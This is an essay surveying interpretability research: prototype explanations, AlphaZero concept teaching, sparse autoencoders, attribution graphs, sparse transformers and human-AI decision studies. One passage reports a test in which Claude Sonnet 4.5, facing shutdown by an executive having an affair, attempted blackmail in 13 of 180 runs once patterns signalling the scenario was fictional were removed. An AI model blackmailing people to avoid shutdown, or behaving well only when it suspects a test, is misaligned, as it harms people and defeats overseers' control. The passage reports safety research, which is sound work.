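Prototype models show pictures, so their features seem not to need names. A pair of matching parts still works as an explanation only if the reader sees the same similarity between them that the model computes. CHiQPM objected to prototype models and doubted that readers see this similarity.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation in *HIVE*, a series of experiments with nearly 1,000 people. For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, participants rated how similar the paired image parts looked. Their ratings differed from the models' similarity scores. Participants also tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even wrong ones.

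This is strong evidence that a picture can mislead in the same way as a label. A model may match two birds' heads because of their colour, their outline or a pattern of pixels that nobody would notice, and the picture doesn't show which. But the participants were using their ordinary sense of similarity, and the results don't show whether they could have learned the model's with practice.

### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

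The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Some of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that the program's internal activity reflected many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. But familiar concepts may not explain the strongest play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different chess model encoded such concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

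Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer of the network, and found it by solving

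minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the layer's activity along the continuation AlphaZero preferred, zₜ⁻ is its activity along a worse one, and v·z is a weighted sum like the score in Ruth's table. The concept must therefore score at least as high at every step of the better plan. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero.

This produced many candidate concepts, some of them well known or useful in only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

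Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, with each studying three or four. They first attempted four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and planned continuations, and finally attempted four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

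| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was new. Another grandmaster might call it a trap, but that word wouldn't explain most of why it works.

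The numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept examples with randomly chosen positions from its games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the human results can't rule out a general benefit from seeing how AlphaZero plays.

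Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it isn't clear that they could say what they had learned. The researchers admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The scores show some ability to recognise the concepts in new positions, but a feature is interpretable only if a person can also state its meaning, which the scores did not measure.

### New words for machine concepts

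*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for concepts like these. Its premise is that machines and people use different concepts to make sense of the world. If researchers call something in a network "sentiment" because it roughly tracks whether a text is positive, readers will assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the network's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out yet. That would help with several of the misleading labels above.

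Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, but they think it would be too cumbersome to use or to combine with other ideas. For example, someone who had to describe a house every time, instead of saying "house", would find it hard to talk about houseboats. A word that a person knows well can turn a long description into a single chunk in working memory.

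They also built a simple version by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the new word's numbers, so that requests containing it produced the kind of response they wanted. One new word made the model far more likely to write answers of a requested length. Another made its guesses more varied when it had to pick a number from 1 to 9, whereas it normally kept choosing 5 or 7.

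Unlike those two words, which gave the model a human concept, a third word stood for what the model itself rated as a good response. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model gave one in rich, effusive language. Asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, it rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second. A reader could learn from this that the model rates refusals poorly.

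These tests show that a model can respond sensibly to a new word, but no experiment in the paper measured whether people learned what the words meant. Learning them may also be slow, since newly defined concepts delayed readers more than anything else in Lage and colleagues' experiments with aliens. A new word probably saves effort only for someone who will use it often.

### Already familiar or possible to learn

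Norrenbrock and colleagues don't say whether features must be interpretable before anyone explains them. That requirement would be too strong, because even z₂ in the blended loan model becomes clear once the bank explains that it is years in the job minus four times the number of missed payments. Ruth can then work out that her own value is −5 and see how to raise it. The chess study is weaker evidence that experts can also learn features that nobody knows how to put into words.

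A more plausible condition is that the intended reader must be able to learn the features in an acceptable amount of time, which varies widely between readers. An applicant may give a refusal letter one minute, so its features must be familiar or explainable in a sentence. Someone who identifies birds for a living could spend ten minutes on each of the 50 features in the 2023 classifier and finish in about eight hours. At that rate, the version with 719 features would take about 120 hours, even though both versions use about five per class. Learning time therefore depends more on the total number of features than on the number used for each decision.

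A feature's meaning also has to stay the same from case to case, and the meaning of the red-eye feature for cowbirds apparently changed. Leakage causes a similar problem, because the reader learns what the label means while the model uses something else.

People may learn to recognise a feature and still be unable to judge whether a model should use it. This hardly matters in chess, where a concept is worth learning if it helps a player win. But a bank might teach its staff to recognise a new feature that predicts missed payments, and they might become very good at recognising it without realising that it mostly reflects where applicants live. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the feature with things people already understand and care about.

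## Whether few features can explain a language model's output

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. People can understand these inputs, but the output is still not easy to explain, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens and the answer may depend on how they relate to one another. Between the prompt and the answer, the model also calculates a huge number of values that nobody has labelled.

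Individual neurons, the basic units of the network, are hard to label as features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own pattern of activity:

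French = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can detect a concept by multiplying the activity by that concept's pattern, number by number, and adding the results. If only French is present, French scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which the layer can treat as absent. If French and law are both present, each scores 0.5. If all three are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), as if the text had none of them, so packing concepts together like this works only when few are present at once.

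### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack the concepts. It turns the neurons' activity h into a longer list of feature values a, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = ReLU(Mh + b), then ĥ = Mᵀa

Each row of the table M is one feature's pattern, b holds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the following loss small:

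L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature values. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and three features are available, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Error | Penalty | Loss |
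|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Using the third feature alone incurs a smaller penalty than using the other two, although both descriptions rebuild the activity perfectly. The autoencoder turns the third feature down slightly because this lowers the penalty by more than the small error it adds.

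The penalty can also produce a misleading description. Suppose the first neuron means that a text is in French, the second means that it is about law, and the network uses these facts separately. If French legal texts are common, the autoencoder may still learn one feature for "French legal text", because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. The small number of active features is therefore partly a result of the designers' choice to penalize them. The reconstruction error is a partial check, because it would stay high if no small set of features could rebuild the activity.

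### How many features a table of data needs

The features behind a decision are easier to count in a small network. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, trained networks on seven ordinary tables of data and attached a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer of each. The autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activity using only weighted sums, and the network makes its final decision the same way, so they could merge the two steps. The result works like Ruth's loan table, with a weight for each learned feature.

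To give the features meanings, they collected the training cases that strongly activated each one and used a program to look for a short rule describing those cases. In data about people's incomes, for example, one rule was that the person is no older than 20 and works no more than 24 hours a week.

| Data | Columns in the table | Features learned | Average active per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
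| Spam email | 58 | 10 | 3.3 |
| German loans | 21 | 57 | 19 |
| Car ratings | 7 | 88 | 27 |
| Income | 15 | 64 | 28.7 |
| Gestures | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Customers leaving | 11 | 64 | 33 |
| Forest types | 54 | 175 | 115 |

Decisions about cars, income, customers and forests used more learned features than the original data had columns, even though some of the column counts seem to include the outcome. Only the spam model comes close to the 2023 classifier's limit of five features, and it was about as accurate as the network without an autoencoder.

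The rules for the loan data had 2.9 conditions on average, so a reader who checked all 19 rules would have to read about 55 conditions for one decision. The extra reading would help little, because a simple weighted sum of the original columns was just as accurate. But on the forest data, the learned features were far more accurate than such a sum. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that a large number of active features limits interpretability.

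The rules also describe their features incompletely. The rule about young people with short working hours covered 754 of the 1,758 cases that strongly activated its feature, so someone who sees that the feature is active can't conclude that the person is young. The model still used some features that had no rule.

### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A language model needs many more features. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Its features predict the outputs of certain blocks of the model, and one feature can contribute to many later layers. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

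The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active at each token, so a ten-token prompt would involve over 2,000. Spending a minute on each of the 30 million would take 57 years without a break. The argument about operating systems does not apply here because it relied on a total small enough to learn.

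An attribution graph shows how the active features led to one particular output token. It has a node for each active feature, each input token and each likely output. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is

activation of the first feature × weight between them

and a feature's incoming connections add up to its total input, as the rows of Ruth's table add up to her score. To make this possible, the researchers hold fixed the model's attention, which controls what information it draws from earlier tokens. They also add error nodes for whatever the features fail to rebuild.

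Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore their signs, convert each node's incoming connections into shares that add up to 1, and put the shares in a table A. They then calculate

B = A + A² + A³ + …

which adds up the influence along paths of every length. If features for "Dallas" supplied 60% of the input to features for "Texas", and those supplied half of the input to "say Austin", the path through Texas would have a strength of 0.3. A program then removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

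Researchers choose how much of the graph to remove. Ameisen and colleagues compared four settings on one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is one of the most direct measurements of what a shorter explanation leaves out. Even with 27 nodes, more than the 2023 claim allows, the graph misses about two-fifths.

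The researchers group similar nodes by hand to shrink the graph further. When the model formed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital". All three mattered because the word begins with D, so the researchers drew them as one box. This resembles chunking, except that an expert forms the chunks before the reader sees them.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

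*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

The graph suggested that it did some of both. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer.

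The researchers tested this by changing the original model's activity. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote outputting a capital, it produced answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state, since memorising "Dallas, Austin" would not explain why swapping in the "California" features produces "Sacramento".

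The finished explanation has only a handful of boxes, and anyone who knows some American geography can follow it. But like the bank's letter to Ruth, it is short partly because it leaves things out. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph also explains only one token, so a reply of 200 tokens would need 200 graphs.

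Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features active on option B, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Other failures come from showing only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote a "can't answer" response, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about a partly familiar name, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

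Ameisen and colleagues say that each feature needs to make sense on its own so that nobody has to think about all of them at once. This is closer to saying that people can read a model part by part than to setting a fixed limit on the number of parts. They still find the graphs hard to read, since a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### Models trained with few connections

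Designers can also make the language model itself sparse, instead of adding a second network to find sparse features. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. Wong and colleagues studied a similar idea applied to only the final layer.

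The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task well when every other part was fixed at its average value. Doing well meant reaching a loss of 0.15, or giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

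The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. This fully explains how the model does the task, at least on the examples the researchers used.

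Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the lists are nested. Gao and colleagues saw that this average falls as a list gets longer, so the model might mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05. The model did make this mistake, even with all its other parts working, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

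Gao and colleagues used a description with few parts to predict an error they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a list of plausible labels. But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A full account of what the bracket circuit's components do would also have to cover their 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217.

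Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both, but the team struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

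A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that a small part of a model's activity has an unusually large role in reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

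J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J measures how a small change in the layer's activity h_ℓ affects the final layer's activity, averaged over 1,000 texts. The model already has a table that converts its final activity into a score for each token. Combining that table with J gives one pattern per token, so each pattern is named after its token.

About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers call the combinations of a few patterns the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

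In 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also represented the intermediate step without using the lens and split this representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside held 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the J-space from changing in response. So a few named patterns seem to account for much of this kind of reasoning.

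These patterns explain much less of the model's other work. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. A short list of these patterns may therefore explain which conclusion a model reached on the way to an answer, but not why it worded the answer as it did.

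Removing the strongest patterns also did less harm to the model's performance on math problems when it wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold information the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

The patterns can reveal reasons that matter to someone checking a model. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared as it read. After the researchers removed such patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It therefore behaved well partly because it recognized that the situation was artificial, though in most runs after the removal it still refused on ethical grounds.

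Twenty-five patterns may amount to fewer than 25 ideas. After the model reads "shark", the patterns include "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After it reads eight animals, they are mostly animal names, and a reader might sum up the whole set as "animals". When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it has already read are among the patterns at any point. Counting patterns therefore raises the same difficulty as counting chunks.

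The names can also be imprecise, because each pattern corresponds to one token and many concepts need several tokens. To test whether patterns kept their meaning in different contexts, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, so the names describe some patterns more accurately than others.

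### Whether the features are the model's own

Everything so far except the sparse models depends on a tool that researchers apply to a trained network, and the tool may not divide the network's activity into the same parts that the network uses. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with "during", they found no feature active for all twelve. Larger sets of features tended to contain more specific ones. The number of features behind an answer therefore depends partly on the size of the set, which the researchers choose.

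Defenders can reply that changing the features changes the output in the expected way, as it did with Texas and California. This shows that the features affect the answer, but not that they are the units the network uses. In the earlier example, strengthening the "French legal text" feature would make a model write more like a French lawyer even if the model represented French and law separately, because strengthening the combined pattern strengthens both.

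The labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features computed an approximate total of 92, another computed the final digit, 5, and together they gave 95. By checking these features on every sum of two numbers below 100, the researchers found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had confused a feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for totals ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

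The features also miss part of the model's activity, 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku version by the researchers' measure. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the relevant blocks of a smaller model with the learned features, its most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases, although they had left out the easiest ones. The version behind each graph always gives the same output as the original only because the error nodes add back what the features miss.

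The error nodes at least show how much is missing. When the researchers traced the refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could see that they had no explanation.

However, a graph can have small errors and still describe the wrong process. For a question about capital cities, a graph with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged these repeated steps, which hid the interaction. If the original model does repeat these steps, the cross-layer graph is easier to read because it misrepresents how the model works.

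Gao and colleagues similarly argue that circuits built from sparse features may partly reflect the abstractions that researchers chose. Their own models avoid this problem because the few connections are part of the model itself. But explaining a small sparse model does not explain the large dense one that people use. To connect the two, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activity between them at each layer. When they changed a sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

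Even in the sparse models, a list of active features would not always be enough to explain the output. The bracket circuit represents how deeply a list is nested by how strongly a feature is active, so a reader needs to know the feature's value as well as its name. Gao and colleagues also found that concepts in the more complex tasks were still spread over several nodes that had other functions too. They accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. If so, a short explanation of those things would leave out part of what matters, whichever features it used.

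## Whether understandable decisions lead to better human decisions

People often want to understand a model so they can use it well. A loan officer who can see why the bank's model rejects applicants should be better able to notice when it rejects someone who would have repaid. Researchers have tested this idea by giving people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and counting how many of their final decisions are right.

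### Measuring the person and the model together

These experiments compare the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people who see the model's advice before deciding. Researchers call it human augmentation when the advice makes people more accurate than they were alone, and complementary performance or synergy when people with advice also do better than the model alone. Suppose loan officers are right 70% of the time, the model 85%, and officers with the model's advice 80%. The advice has helped the officers, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone.

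Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that people follow. With two possible answers, everyone who rejects a wrong one gives the right one, so overreliance also shows how often people correct the model's errors. With more than two, a person can reject the model's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer.

Overreliance can be reasonable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the model, but the usual measure counts this as a failure whenever the model is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the model.

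For decisions with two possible answers, the accuracy of people with advice is

T = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that people follow, and w is the share of its wrong answers that they follow. An explanation that persuades people to agree more often raises both r and w, so it can leave T unchanged.

In an invented example, a bank asks its officers which of 100 past borrowers repaid their loans. Working alone, the officers get 75 right, and a machine learning model gets 80 right.

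| | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the model | 84 | 92 |
| Final decisions that are right | 84 | 84 |

The explanation leads the officers to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so overreliance rises from 50% to 70% and accuracy stays the same.

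If the model were right about 95 borrowers and the officers changed their habits in the same way, the officers' accuracy would rise from about 90% to 94%. The explanation would appear to help, even though the officers had become worse at catching the model's mistakes and the model alone would still be more accurate.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that many earlier studies used models much more accurate than their participants. In one, people alone spotted deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the model 87%, and the two together 75%. Explanations could raise accuracy in such a study just by making people follow the model more often. The team therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

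The study had 1,626 participants, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer to a logic question. Participants earned more for right answers. Those judging reviews could also earn a bonus, but not by always copying the model.

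On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, not a significant difference. None of the explanations significantly improved people's accuracy beyond showing the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to help people when the model was right and mislead them when it was wrong, much as in the invented bank. For the book reviews, people who saw this explanation did better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

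Length is unlikely to be the main reason the explanations failed to help, because they were already short. In one version, an expert marked a single phrase for each side of a review. The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then followed its uncertain answers less often but were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because they couldn't tell which of those answers were wrong. They still liked this approach. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert's version found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

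### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

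That was the average for people and AI together compared with whichever was better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average compared with people alone was +0.64. So AI usually helped people, but on average, using only the more accurate of the two would have been better.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and models performed together. Compared with the better of the person or the model alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, the average gain was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Expertise did not seem to matter either, since the average loss against the better of the two was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

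Whether people or the AI did the task better alone was a better predictor. When people were better, working with the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, researchers used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, knowing about birds may help people more than knowing how the model identifies them.

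Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That seems sensible if the aim is accuracy, but the experiments they compared may have differed in many ways besides whether they included explanations. The analysis also groups all kinds of explanation together, so it can't show whether short ones work better than long ones.

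The same team's newer analysis was more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, and people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. Only 171 results also included the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

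This does not show that the explanations caused the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and they made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. A larger gain over people alone could also mean that explanations persuaded people to follow an accurate AI more often, as with the model that was right about 95 borrowers. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often people followed the AI's mistakes.

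Workers recruited from online task sites gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from Mechanical Turk may not apply to doctors or loan officers.

### Making people think first

An explanation can't help somebody who doesn't think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people consider a problem before accepting an AI's advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

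Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see it. The table combines these last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
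| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that encouraged thought reduced overreliance, although people using them still did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who worked without it. The designs did not improve overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people using these designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The designs apparently improved accuracy by leading people to reject bad advice, but reduced it by leading them to reject some good advice too.

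People saw the same explanation whether or not they had to wait or choose first, so its length can't have caused the difference in overreliance. The explanation also contained a clue to the AI's mistakes, because people could see what was missing by comparing the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph.

People tended to prefer and trust the designs in which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The designs that encouraged thought seemed to help people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, these designs raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% in this group. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

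### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the model's answer is right. In their main example, a program says that a maze has a way out, and a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the program also draws the route, the person only has to see whether it crosses a wall. This can confirm the program's answer but not refute it, because another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

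Even an inaccurate model can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time can always tell when it is. The person accepts the model's right answers and works out the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in five of these, including experiments on mazes and trivia questions, the explanations let people check the model's answer. All five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also did, but in those the model's answer and confidence alone were enough to produce it. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and tasks with easily checked answers may differ from the rest in other ways.

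Whether an explanation lets people check a model's answer depends on the question as well as the form of the explanation. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise does not confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

By this standard, an explanation can be too short. Fok and Weld imagine a program that identifies the closest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing a person only the route to that exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would, because the person could then compare them. The person could do this without keeping all three routes in mind, but would still have to trust that the program had found the shortest route to each exit.

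An explanation can also take too long to check, and Fok and Weld give the weights of a large linear model as an example. But even a short list of weights, such as Ruth's four-row table, lets a loan officer confirm that her score is 0, not that she would fail to repay. A forty-row table would have the same problem and take longer to read. A short explanation could still help the officer check the data. If it shows that Ruth's two missed payments mattered most, the officer can check her payment record first.

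### Better decisions are not the same as understanding

People may understand explanations even when the explanations don't improve their decisions. Bansal and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final answers but didn't test whether they could predict the model's output for a new review. An officer might know Ruth's loan table by heart and know exactly what would have changed her refusal, but still be unable to tell which refusals are mistakes, because repayment also depends on things the form doesn't record, such as a future illness.

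People can also make better decisions without understanding the model. Someone can check a program's route through a maze by following it, without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld accept that, for a single decision, an explanation need not be faithful to the model's reasoning if it lets a person check the answer. Conversely, in the apartment study, people who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its prices best but did not get better at correcting an absurd price.

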